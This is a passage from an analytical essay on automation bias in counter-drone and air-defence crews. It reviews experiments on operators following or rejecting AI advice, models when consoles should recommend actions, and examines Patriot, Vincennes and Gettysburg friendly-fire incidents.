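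Seeing a machine fail is a well-documented cause of distrust. Jovchevski and colleagues describe research in which people avoided an algorithm after watching it make errors, even though it clearly outperformed them. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* suggests that people expect automation to be perfect and so give its errors disproportionate weight. In one experiment that Romeo and Conti review, people who saw a system's strengths first relied on it too much, while people who saw its weaknesses first underestimated it. A crew that first uses new software while it is faulty may therefore distrust it long after the faults are fixed.

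*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites research suggesting that an aid that is right less than about 70% to 75% of the time can leave people worse off than having none, so rejecting such an aid isn't aversion to automation.

Asking operators whether they trust the software won't reliably reveal either problem. In another study in the review, radiologists rated advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but relied on it anyway. Three other studies found no automation bias, but participants tended to accept recommendations that matched what they already believed and to doubt the rest. An operator who expects every drone from the east to be hostile could readily accept the software's "hostile" labels and question its "friendly" ones.

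An operator who can't tell right recommendations from wrong ones will make both kinds of mistake, accepting some wrong recommendations and rejecting some right ones. Making the operator more sceptical only replaces some commission errors with mistaken rejections. To reduce both, the operator needs better evidence or more skill in reading it.

### Nine countries and West Point

The experiments closest to an operator's task of identifying aircraft began with a survey of 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*). Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. They practised on five pictures with immediate feedback and no time limit. They then judged ten more, with 10 seconds for each of the five easier pictures and 7 seconds for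 each of the five harder ones, in which one of the features was completely hidden.

After each answer, participants usually received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", described as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. It was right about half the time, at random. In one round out of nine, on average, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

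Horowitz and Kahn measured how often people changed their answers after AI advice and compared this with an index of each person's knowledge, familiarity and experience with AI. The predicted rate of changing answers was 20% for people with the least AI background, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. They conclude that beginners are averse to AI, people with a little knowledge rely on it too much, and experts rely on it about as much as they should.

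The rates alone don't establish this, because a person who changes an answer may be correcting a mistake. Some better evidence comes from people who had done badly during practice. The share of their changes that were improvements rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased. But only 25 of about 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI completely correctly, so the estimates for experts are uncertain.

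In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course on international relations, and 236 completed the test. They compared these cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Their main analysis covers AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

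Kahn and colleagues report that following wrong AI advice made up 3.9% of the cadets' trials and 9.0% of the public's, and that rejecting correct advice made up 44.4% and 45.1%. These figures are easy to misread because they seem to be percentages of all easier trials with AI advice, although a participant could follow wrong advice only in the half where the advice was wrong. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 524 such trials, and the reported total is 516. For the public, the expected total is about 1,560 and the reported total is 1,592.

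| Following wrong AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all easier trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Share of trials with wrong advice, if half was wrong | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Rate predicted by the model restricted to wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Share of wrong-advice trials in which the first answer was right (rough estimate) | 10% | 35% |

The third and fourth rows nearly agree, which supports this reading, and 8.3% and 18.2% are the better figures to quote. The last row estimates the rate among people whose first answer was right, since only they could change it to match wrong advice. This estimate assumes that first answers were as accurate as in practice, where the cadets got 77% right and the public 52%.

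The cadets caught less than 92% of the wrong advice, because a cadet who misidentified the aircraft and then received advice that repeated the mistake had no reason to change the answer and did not count as following the advice. On the same assumption about accuracy, the cadets ended up with the right answer in only about 69% of the trials with wrong advice, and the public in about 34%.

The figures for rejecting correct advice have a bigger problem, because they probably count everyone who did not change their answer as rejecting the advice, including people who had been right from the start and agreed with it. If half of the advice was right, the cadets "rejected" correct advice in 229 of about 258 trials (89%), and the public in 718 of about 796 (90%). Cadets who could usually identify the aircraft themselves are unlikely to have disagreed with correct advice that often.

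If the practice scores are a fair guide, correct advice contradicted the cadets' first answer in about 59 trials, and they rejected it about half the time. The public rejected such advice about 80% of the time. These estimates depend heavily on the assumed accuracy. If only 65% of the cadets' first answers were right under the time limit, their rejection rate would be about 68%. The published counts therefore don't establish that the two groups were equally averse to the advice, or that aversion was more common than automation bias. Since the advice was no better than a coin toss, participants who ignored all of it would have done no worse on average, though they couldn't have known this.

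### Why the cadets did better

The difference in following wrong advice is probably real. It remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex. The cadets' odds of following wrong advice were about 61% lower, but they made only 20 such errors, so the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%.

The reason is less clear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in decision-making and AI may have helped, but acknowledge they can't prove it. The cadets scored higher than the public on AI background (0.41 versus 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1). Based on the nine-country study, one would expect this to have an effect, but AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice once the model included the other factors.

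Skill at the task is another possible explanation. The public scored 52% in practice, about what guessing between "friendly" and "enemy" would give, and people who are guessing have little reason to prefer their own answer to the software's. The model adjusts for practice scores, but five pictures are a rough measure of skill, so the adjustment probably doesn't remove all of the cadets' advantage in skill. If skill is the main reason, teaching operators to recognise drones could reduce automation bias more than teaching them about AI.

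The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the "tested" advisers were no more accurate than the others. The claim of testing was enough to influence the cadets, so crews need to know what the tests measured.

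### What this means for counter-drone crews

The cadets' results suggest that people with only seconds to decide don't simply do what an AI recommends. They are weaker evidence about how often a counter-drone crew would catch a wrong recommendation, because the experiment differed from a crew's job in ways that probably made automation bias less likely.

The most important difference is that participants identified the aircraft before seeing the advice, whereas command software usually shows its label and recommended weapon before the operator has formed a view. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment in which people were significantly more likely to agree with an AI's mistakes if they saw its assessment before making their own. Swaroop and colleagues got similar results with their alien puzzles.

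Participants also had no time to become complacent. Each received AI advice about four or five times on average, and about half of it was wrong, whereas an operator in the field might have software that has been right 300 times in a row. Participants didn't have to divide their attention among a swarm of aircraft or choose a weapon. The experiment couldn't measure omission errors, because participants who received no advice couldn't revise their answers.

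The comparison between the groups also has weaknesses. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that the task had not changed, but they accept that some of the cadets' higher AI scores came from greater exposure to AI tools since 2022. The public sample also came from nine countries, while the cadets came from one selective academy. American students tested in the same month would have been a better comparison group. Kahn and colleagues recommend similar experiments with non-commissioned officers, other branches of the military and officers later in their careers.

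Romeo and Conti conclude that professional experience is the best protection against automation bias, but in one study they review, it protected radiologists only partly. When an AI gave wrong assessments of mammograms, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from about 80% to 20%, and that of very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%.

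## Recommending an action versus showing the evidence

If experience only partly protects operators from accepting bad recommendations, changing what the screen shows might protect them more. Suppose a track is heading for a base. One console displays "Track 14: Gun 2" beside an accept button. Another displays the camera image, the time to impact, the friendly flights due from that direction and the weapons within range, and leaves the operator to choose a weapon. Both may use the same sensors and calculations. The second console gives the operator no recommendation to accept, so a calculation error is less likely to lead to a bad shot. But the operator needs more time and may make a worse choice than the software would have.

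### Automating information and automating the choice

*Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes four stages of work that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. It calls the first two "information automation" and the last two "decision automation". In drone defence, a radar acquires information, and a program that calculates the time to impact analyses it. Weapon-target pairing is part of choosing an action, and turning and firing the gun carries it out.

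A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. Parasuraman and colleagues give the example of THAAD, a US system that intercepts ballistic missiles. It heavily automates the first three stages, but a human controls whether a specific action goes ahead. A counter-drone console that acts only with the operator's consent is automated in much the same way, while one that acts unless the operator vetoes it automates the last stage as well. Parasuraman and colleagues recommend automating the information stages as far as necessary. For decisions that could kill people, they recommend automating the choice of action only moderately, unless the software is perfectly reliable.

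The boundary is harder to draw on a real screen. The label "hostile" is information about a track, but if the rules of engagement allow fire at any hostile track, the label almost determines what the operator will do. Similarly, a list of pairings sorted by the software's score effectively recommends the top one, even if the word "recommended" never appears.

### Experiments with imperfect aids

In a 1990 experiment by Crocoll and Coury, participants identified and engaged targets in a simulated air-defence task. An imperfect aid gave them either status information about a target or a recommendation about what it was. Parasuraman and colleagues report that wrong advice did more damage when it came as a recommendation. The recommendation concerned the target's identity, not the weapon, so the result is as much a reason for caution about the "hostile" label as about the proposed effector.

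In 2007, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman studied a task closer to weapon-target pairing. On a map of a simulated battlefield, participants had to find the most dangerous enemy unit and then choose a friendly unit to engage it. The researchers compared four kinds of aid and made the advice correct either 80% or 60% of the time.

| What the aid displayed | Accuracy when the aid was right | Accuracy when the aid was wrong |
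|---|---|---|
| Possible pairings with distances and similar data | Smallest gain | No significant loss |
| All pairings, ranked | Larger gain | Large loss |
| The three best pairings | Larger still | Large loss |
| The single best pairing | Largest gain | Large loss |

Correct recommendations also made participants significantly faster, which matters a great deal to someone with 3.5 seconds per drone. But when the ranking was wrong, the accuracy of people with the ranked list fell drastically, even though the list showed them every alternative. A console that lists alternatives below its first choice may therefore give the operator little protection against a wrong recommendation.

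Wrong advice did more harm when the aid was right 80% of the time than when it was right 60% of the time, which fits the earlier point that operators check good software less. Parasuraman and colleagues explain the difference between the displays by who evaluates the options. People given only information can see the raw data and still have to judge how good each option is. If the software ranks the options, they may stop judging them and may stop looking for ones it left out.

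The comparison slightly favors the information display, though, because an unranked list has no top option for people to copy and so can't mislead them with a bad ranking. Wrong information in the list can still mislead them.

In *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had 27 pilots each fly 20 simulated approaches on which ice built up on the aircraft. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that reported the icing condition, and nine had a command display that told them how to respond. Accurate information from either display helped pilots handle the ice. When the information was inaccurate, pilots did worse than those with no aid, especially with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Sarter and Schroeder conclude that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the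 aid is perfectly reliable. Because each group had only nine pilots, the direction of this result is more trustworthy than its size.

Air traffic controllers have a similar weakness. *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance* (Rovira and Parasuraman, 2007) found that controllers detected conflicts between aircraft better and sooner with reliable automation than they did manually, but that imperfect automation made their performance significantly worse. Detecting a conflict belongs to the information stages, so removing the recommended action would not have removed this problem.

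How much a counter-drone operator benefits from seeing evidence depends on where the evidence comes from. The operator can't use a label that reads "hostile, 97%" to catch a faulty classification, because the same classifier produced the label.

A recommendation may also reverse the order in which people reason. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) compares two kinds of AI support for pilots who have to divert to another airport. Pilots normally establish the facts, list the airports, weigh the risks and benefits of each, and then decide. If the aid starts by recommending an airport, they have to work backwards from that answer to evaluate it. The alternative, called continuous support, helps pilots assess the surrounding airports all along and recommends one only at the end. In their comments, the pilots favoured quick access to information over recommendations. But stated preferences are weak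 evidence about which errors people would catch. A flight crew can also start assessing airports long before it needs one, while the drone operator in the earlier example has 35 seconds from the end of classification.

### Consent compared with veto

Fewer experiments have studied the last of the four stages, carrying out the action, and they bear less directly on drone defence. In a 2002 study by Ruff, Narayanan and Draper, people searched for targets with several simulated remotely operated vehicles. They either controlled the vehicles by hand, approved the automation's proposals, or let it act unless they objected. Researchers call the third arrangement "management by exception", and it corresponds to veto supervision. Performance was clearly better when people approved the automation's proposals than under either of the other arrangements.

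*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (Hancock, 2013) tested 12 professional pilots. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified the target, and the pilot made the final decision to release the weapon. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task than they did under full automation, and they flew with less tracking error than under manual control. Hancock concludes that pilots should keep control of weapon release because they perform better that way. One possible reason is that people stay more alert when the system can't act without them.

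Neither result directly shows how often an operator would stop a wrong shot before a countdown ended. A commander needs that rate, and the number of drones that would get through while the system waited for approval, to choose between consent and veto.

### How general the pattern is

Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis. They ranked the versions of each system from least to most automated, then used Kendall's tau, a correlation that runs from −1 to 1, to test whether performance rose or fell with automation. Performance tended to be better with more automation while the automation worked (+0.51), but worse when it broke down and people had to take over by hand (−0.34).

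Onnasch and colleagues then looked separately at the six experiments that compared support for analysing information with support for choosing an action. The correlations were much stronger in these experiments, at +0.68 and −0.90. They concluded that people become much more vulnerable to failures once the automation chooses actions for them.

The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. It evidently comes from only two of the six experiments, because the other four have no score for performance after a breakdown. A breakdown also differs from a wrong recommendation because people usually notice when an aid stops working, whereas an operator who accepts a bad pairing sees a console that appears to be working perfectly. The experiments on battlefield targeting and icing are better evidence about wrong recommendations, but neither contributed to the −0.90. The method also counts only whether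 each difference was statistically significant, so it does not show how many errors a designer would prevent by leaving the recommendation out.

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object that only four of the 18 experiments tested anyone other than students. In one of those four, military personnel did worse with more automation even when it was working. Two found no significant difference in performance, and in the fourth, Sarter and Schroeder's, pilots did better. Jamieson and Skraaning also tested licensed nuclear power plant operators in a full simulator. More automation made no significant difference to the operators' routine performance, and it improved their awareness of what was going on. Jamieson and Skraaning argue that a system's level of automation predicts little about complex work, and that researchers should consider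 abandoning the concept.

This is a good argument against treating the meta-analysis as a design rule, but it is much weaker evidence that wrong recommendations are harmless to professionals. Only one of the five experiments has a score for performance after a breakdown. The icing experiment's score counts only the benefit of accurate information and omits the larger loss pilots suffered from inaccurate commands. A small experiment can also find no significant difference when a real one exists. Wickens (2017) defends the trade-off in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* and argues that adjusting the model can meet some of the concerns about its use in design.

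### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has recently tested software on professionals, in one case on almost the same task that counter-drone software performs. In its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) series, companies and an Air Force team write small programs for one step of battle management, and military crews then work with and without them. The first sprint took place in Las Vegas in April 2025, according to CSIAC's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions*. The Air Force said that AI made planning seven times faster in that experiment, with no more mistakes than humans made.

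*Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Henley, 2025), written for the Air Force, describes the August 2025 experiment DASH 2. It tested software for a step called "match effectors", choosing the best available weapon for an identified target. Seven teams had two weeks to build their tools. Evaluators then compared the speed, quantity and quality of crews' work with and without the software. The software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as the humans did. Henley reports that it was about as accurate as the humans, and that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

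Major General Robert Claude said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. However, not all of the software's plans would have worked. The errors were subtle, such as not accounting for the kind of sensor the weather required. Claude concluded that a human would have to make sure the plans were viable "for the foreseeable future".

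A human would probably be unable to check every solution at the rate the software produced them. Two of the companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each of 6,000 solutions would need almost 17 hours. If 70% were valid, 1,800 would be wrong. In practice the crew would look at the few solutions the software ranked highest, so they would again be working from a ranked list, as in the battlefield experiment.

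DASH 3 followed in September, with crews from the United States, Canada and Britain and a wider range of problems, such as planning an airstrike or protecting a drifting ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (2026) that the evaluators judged 97% of the best tool's plans viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the humans' plans. The tools took less than a minute, while the humans took about 19 minutes.

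The gap of 49 percentage points probably exaggerates the software's advantage in ordinary work. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, told Breaking Defense in *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) that the organisers had deliberately put the crews under stress and outside their normal training. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of unfamiliar briefing, which the humans partly forgot. The company behind the best tool had reworked all the data beforehand so its program could read them. The 97% is also the best result among several tools, and selecting the top result afterwards tends to overstate how well that tool performs.

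The Air Force has published how often the software was right, how often humans were right and how fast each worked, but not how often operators caught the software's errors. It also reported that the crews came to trust the tools more. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, described some outputs as "about 80% solutions" and said that this increased her trust. That may be a sensible reaction to a useful first draft, but it would be a bad sign if the crews also began to accept the faulty parts of the outputs. The published results don't show whether they did.

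The missing figure, how many invalid recommendations the crews accepted, should have been easy to collect because the evaluators had already judged which recommendations were valid. A third group of crews, given the same data neatly organised but no recommended weapon, would also have tested whether the recommendation itself caused errors. Official accounts of the 2026 experiments still emphasise speed. Host (2026), in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*, reports faster decisions and better teamwork between humans and machines in one experiment, and Henley (2026) says a two-week DASH could significantly accelerate attacks.

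### When a recommendation is worth having

A recommendation helps when it is right and hurts when it is wrong, so its value depends on how often each happens and how much each matters. Let $e$ be the share of the software's recommendations that are wrong. In the cases where the software is right, displaying the recommendation lowers the operator's error rate by $b$, compared with displaying only the evidence. In the cases where it is wrong, displaying it raises the operator's error rate by $h$. Let $C_r$ be the average cost of an operator's error when the software is right, typically a hostile drone that gets through. Let $C_w$ be the average cost of an error when the software is wrong, which may be a friendly aircraft shot down. The recommendation is worth displaying if

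$$(1-e)\,b\,C_r > e\,h\,C_w$$

The two sides are equal when the software's error rate is

$$e^* = \frac{b\,C_r}{b\,C_r + h\,C_w}$$

Below $e^*$ the console should recommend, and above it the console should display only the evidence.

For example, suppose the software is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, and operators have time to look at the evidence. When the software is right, they make errors in 3% of cases with a recommendation and 10% without one, so $b$ is 0.07. When it is wrong, they make errors in 60% of cases with a recommendation and 25% without one, so $h$ is 0.35. Operators then make about 58 errors with recommendations (28.5 plus 30) and about 107 with evidence alone (95 plus 12.5). If all errors are equally serious, recommending an action is better as long as the software is wrong in less than about 17% of cases.

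If an error does five times as much harm when the software is wrong, the break-even rate falls to 3.8%. The software's error rate is 5%, so the evidence display is then better, even though operators make almost twice as many errors with it.

Time pressure also changes the answer. A hurried operator who sees only the evidence may not choose anything before the drone arrives, which makes $b$ larger. That operator also has little chance to use the evidence to avoid a mistake, which makes $h$ smaller. The table compares the example with an invented hurried case.

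| | Time to check | Hurried |
|---|---|---|
| Operator errors when the software is right, with recommendation | 3% | 5% |
| Operator errors when the software is right, evidence only | 10% | 35% |
| Operator errors when the software is wrong, with recommendation | 60% | 80% |
| Operator errors when the software is wrong, evidence only | 25% | 70% |
| Break-even rate if all errors cost the same | 17% | 75% |
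| Break-even rate if $C_w$ is 5 times $C_r$ | 3.8% | 37.5% |
| Break-even rate if $C_w$ is 100 times $C_r$ | 0.2% | 2.9% |

For most hurried decisions, the software should recommend an action. But when an error could be as serious as shooting down a crewed helicopter (the bottom row), software that is wrong 5% of the time should not recommend the shot, even to a hurried operator. The right display for a jammer can therefore differ from the right one for a gun on the same console.

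With 70% validity, the software in DASH 2 had an error rate of 30%, well above the 17% at which the two displays break even in the unhurried example. The single algorithm change would have brought the error rate below 10%, making the recommendation worth displaying.

The calculation needs the software's error rate at the site where the crew will work. If operators check better software less carefully, an update that lowers $e$ also raises $h$, and a unit that measured $h$ before the update would overestimate the benefit.

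### From students and pilots to drone crews

The direction of the effect probably carries over to counter-drone crews, since it appears both in a battlefield simulation and among pilots, who had strong professional reasons to distrust a bad command. The sizes of $b$ and $h$ will probably differ, because they depend on how well people do the job without help. An expert who can quickly read a radar picture and a camera image gains less from a correct recommendation and is more likely to notice a wrong one. A new operator may gain a lot from correct recommendations but be almost unable to catch wrong ones.

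Pilots in familiar icing conditions may be a poor model for counter-drone crews. Drone types and tactics change quickly, so a crew will often be more like the pilots who faced unfamiliar icing, and inaccurate information harmed those pilots' performance more.

If fielded software is wrong less often than the aid in the battlefield experiment, operators will find its errors harder to catch, and each error might do more harm than the experiment suggests.

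Participants in that experiment had to find one target and choose one unit to engage it. In a ten-drone attack, the evidence display could also keep the operator from reaching some of the drones. The battle managers in DASH 2 resemble these crews more closely than students or airline pilots do, and they were already choosing weapons for targets.

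## What air-defence accidents show

Unlike the participants in these experiments, who were in no danger, air-defence crews have approved real missile launches while believing that an enemy was about to kill them. Some of those missiles hit friendly or civilian aircraft. Investigations of these accidents show how crews approve launches under such pressure, although the military often withholds details of what was on their screens.

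Approval can fail in three ways. A crew may defer to a wrong output even when contrary evidence is available, disbelieve a correct one, or have such poor information that even a careful check would support the wrong answer.

### A friendly jet labelled as a missile

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only with an operator's approval, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft.

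The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait early on 23 March, local time. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the British board of inquiry's findings. As the jet began its descent, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew's screen showed such a missile coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge to the aircraft's transponder and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

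The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached their headquarters through a radio relay and couldn't see the wider airspace. They also lacked the codes for an unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The classification criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world. The board thought the criteria should have matched the known Iraqi threat more closely.

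The crew checked the label, but the check gave the same wrong answer. The mistake came mainly from bad information, since the crew had no readily available evidence that the track was friendly. Deference to the system also played some part. The board found that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, but waiting could have killed them if the missile had been real.

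The American investigation attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board reached a broader conclusion, listing the transponder as one of eight contributory factors, along with the rules of engagement.

### An order that became an approval

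After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second check before any Patriot fired. Hawley (2017) reports in *Patriot Wars* that units kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. Hawley is an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades and led the Army's effort to improve operators' vigilance after 2003.

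About ten days after the first accident, radar interference produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted the batteries to prepare, but they were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to find, the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor destroyed the aircraft, killing the pilot.

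The standby arrangement had turned veto supervision into a kind of approval by consent, because a person had to act before the weapon could fire. But that action was also the ordinary way to prepare a launcher. The director either didn't know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode, and so authorised a shot without intending to. Being more sceptical of the false track would not have helped, because he thought he had not yet decided whether to fire.

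An Army board concluded that there had been enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch, and recommended a reprimand for the director. Hawley considers that judgment hindsight bias, and thinks the crews in both accidents did what the Army had trained them to do.

Hawley counts these two accidents among 11 Patriot engagements of supposed ballistic missiles, although Patriot had labelled the Tornado as a different kind of missile. In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements. The third was an attack on a Patriot battery by a US F-16 pilot, who destroyed it after its radar locked on to him.

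Even a fairly accurate classifier can produce such a high share of mistakes if friendly aircraft far outnumber missiles. Suppose a radar mistakes one in 5,000 friendly aircraft for a missile but identifies every missile correctly. If 10,000 friendly flights pass and the enemy launches nine missiles, the crew receives 11 recommendations to fire, two of which are wrong. If the enemy launched 98 missiles instead, only two of 100 recommendations would be wrong, with the same classifier. An operator who learned to trust the software during a heavy attack may therefore trust it too much when there are few missiles.

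### What retraining changed

In 1992 Hawley wrote a working paper warning about the Army's plans to rely on Patriot's automatic mode. He says a senior specialist on the Army's investigating team later told him the paper had predicted everything that happened. Hawley has an obvious interest in this account, but the British board, which was investigating a different question, also found that the Army had trained crews to trust the system.

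Hawley's explanation begins with the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles made the Army complacent. The Army then used less experienced crews and gave them less training. That training concentrated on certifying crews through what the Army's own board called "rote drills". A crew that has practised only the correct sequence of buttons is poorly prepared for a false track. Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever the policy on human control.

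Crews also found it hard to stay attentive during shifts. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence school, asked how crews could be vigilant at the right time when the job was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

After the accidents, the Army accepted that the system was not always right. It added oversight to the chain of engagement decisions and included incidents like those of 2003 in training. Instructors also began teaching operators how to query the system to confirm or refute a track's classification. This last change comes closest to meeting the conditions for deliberate approval because it gives operators specific evidence to look for.

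The changes did not go as far as Hawley wanted. He wrote in 2017 that the Army had not substantially lengthened training and still moved operators to other jobs before they became proficient. He also reported that mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of software upgrades, particularly when events departed from the test script. He gave no rates, so his account does not show whether retraining made the mistakes rarer.

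In the most drastic change, the Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This rule would probably have saved the Tornado had it been in place earlier. But ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission, and Hawley says the decision in effect took Patriot out of the fight. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles, so the restriction caused no harm.

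### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system automated much of the work of tracking aircraft and pairing them with weapons. The crew believed the airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them, although Aegis had correctly shown it climbing. The decision to fire came about four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar.

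The crew had reasons to expect an attack. They were fighting Iranian boats and had received warnings of an assault that weekend. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, the USS Stark. Investigators suggested that the crew had unconsciously fitted the evidence to the attack they expected, a pattern called "scenario fulfillment".

Some of the crew who reported a descent may not have seen the correct reading, so it isn't clear that this was simply the opposite of the Patriot accidents, with a crew overriding a machine that was right. Ding describes a reconstruction by Kristen Dotterway, a naval captain, in which Aegis changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 to match a number entered by another ship, USS Sides. The old number then passed to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. When the Vincennes crew asked about track 4474,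 they got correct information about the Navy aircraft, which was descending.

Another explanation is that someone misread the range as the altitude. Suppose an aircraft is 20 miles away at 7,000 feet, and a minute later 14 miles away at 9,500 feet. An operator who glances at the wrong column sees a falling number even though the aircraft is climbing. Aegis did not display whether altitude was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper, during combat. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had served in Vietnam on ships with forerunners of Aegis, had pushed the manufacturer, RCA, to add such an indicator in the 1970s, but RCA did not add it.

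If either explanation is right, trusting Aegis more would not have saved the airliner, because the crew thought they were reporting what Aegis showed. A confusing display would have misinformed them even though the system held the correct data. The accident is an example of operators disbelieving Aegis only if crew members saw the correct altitude for the correct aircraft and discounted it. Kahn and colleagues state in a 2024 report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that Aegis also identified the aircraft as civilian. Ding's account of the official investigation mentions only correct altitude data, so the climb is safer to rely on than the civilian identification.

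### USS Gettysburg

Another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, fired two missiles at American F/A-18s over the Red Sea early on 22 December 2024. The jets were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The carrier group had attacked Houthi forces in Yemen, and the Houthis had responded with drones and missiles. One of the cruiser's missiles destroyed a jet just after its two crew members ejected. The other passed one or two aircraft lengths behind a second jet.

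The Navy published a redacted version of its 152-page investigation a year later. Gettysburg's crew saw the two jets as "unknown" rather than "friendly", Air Force Times (2025) reports, and mistook them for Houthi anti-ship cruise missiles. The crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and assumed that IFF and Link 16, the data network ships and aircraft use to share their positions, were working. Both had failed repeatedly in the preceding weeks, and Link 16 had been down for about three hours that evening. The shift changed as the jets were returning, and the new operators didn't know about the IFF fault, according to The Washington Times (2025).

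The operators didn't know about the fault, so they could misjudge what a missing IFF reply meant. Suppose that nine in ten contacts approaching from a certain direction are friendly, that enemies never answer, and that a working IFF system misses 2% of friendly replies. A contact that doesn't answer is then about 85% likely to be an enemy. If an intermittent fault loses half of the friendly replies, the chance falls to about 18%. If the ship can't receive any replies, silence adds no information and the chance stays at 10%. An operator who doesn't know about the fault may reasonably think the question is nearly settled, and so not look for the other evidence they need.

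Investigators found that other evidence was available, including "multiple data points" that should have shown the jets were friendly. They faulted people throughout the chain of command for missing warning signs and relying too much on the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). They judged that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him. They also found that he had lost track of the situation and that his team could not help him regain awareness of it.

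Bad information and deference therefore both contributed, and the evidence for deference is stronger here than in the Tornado case. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship had reduced radar coverage until shortly before the launches because its helicopter was landing, and that a radar plane overhead also had radar trouble. Published accounts do not give the time between the jets' appearance as a threat and the captain's decision, or establish whether Aegis recommended the shots or only showed the wrong identity for the jets.

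The second launch came within about a minute of the first. Someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." But the battle watch captain, the officer monitoring the fight, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. A supervisor's power to stop a weapon was therefore of little use when it was most obviously needed.

The Navy's U.S. Fleet Forces Command, in *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), also blamed a lack of joint training, the cruiser crew's reluctance to challenge mistakes, and poor cohesion in the carrier group. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. As air-defence commander, it was responsible for telling the group's aircraft from the enemy's.

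### Tower 22 and Port Shuaiba

The opposite mistake is not firing at an enemy drone. On 28 January 2024, an attack drone hit Tower 22, a small American base in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70 people.

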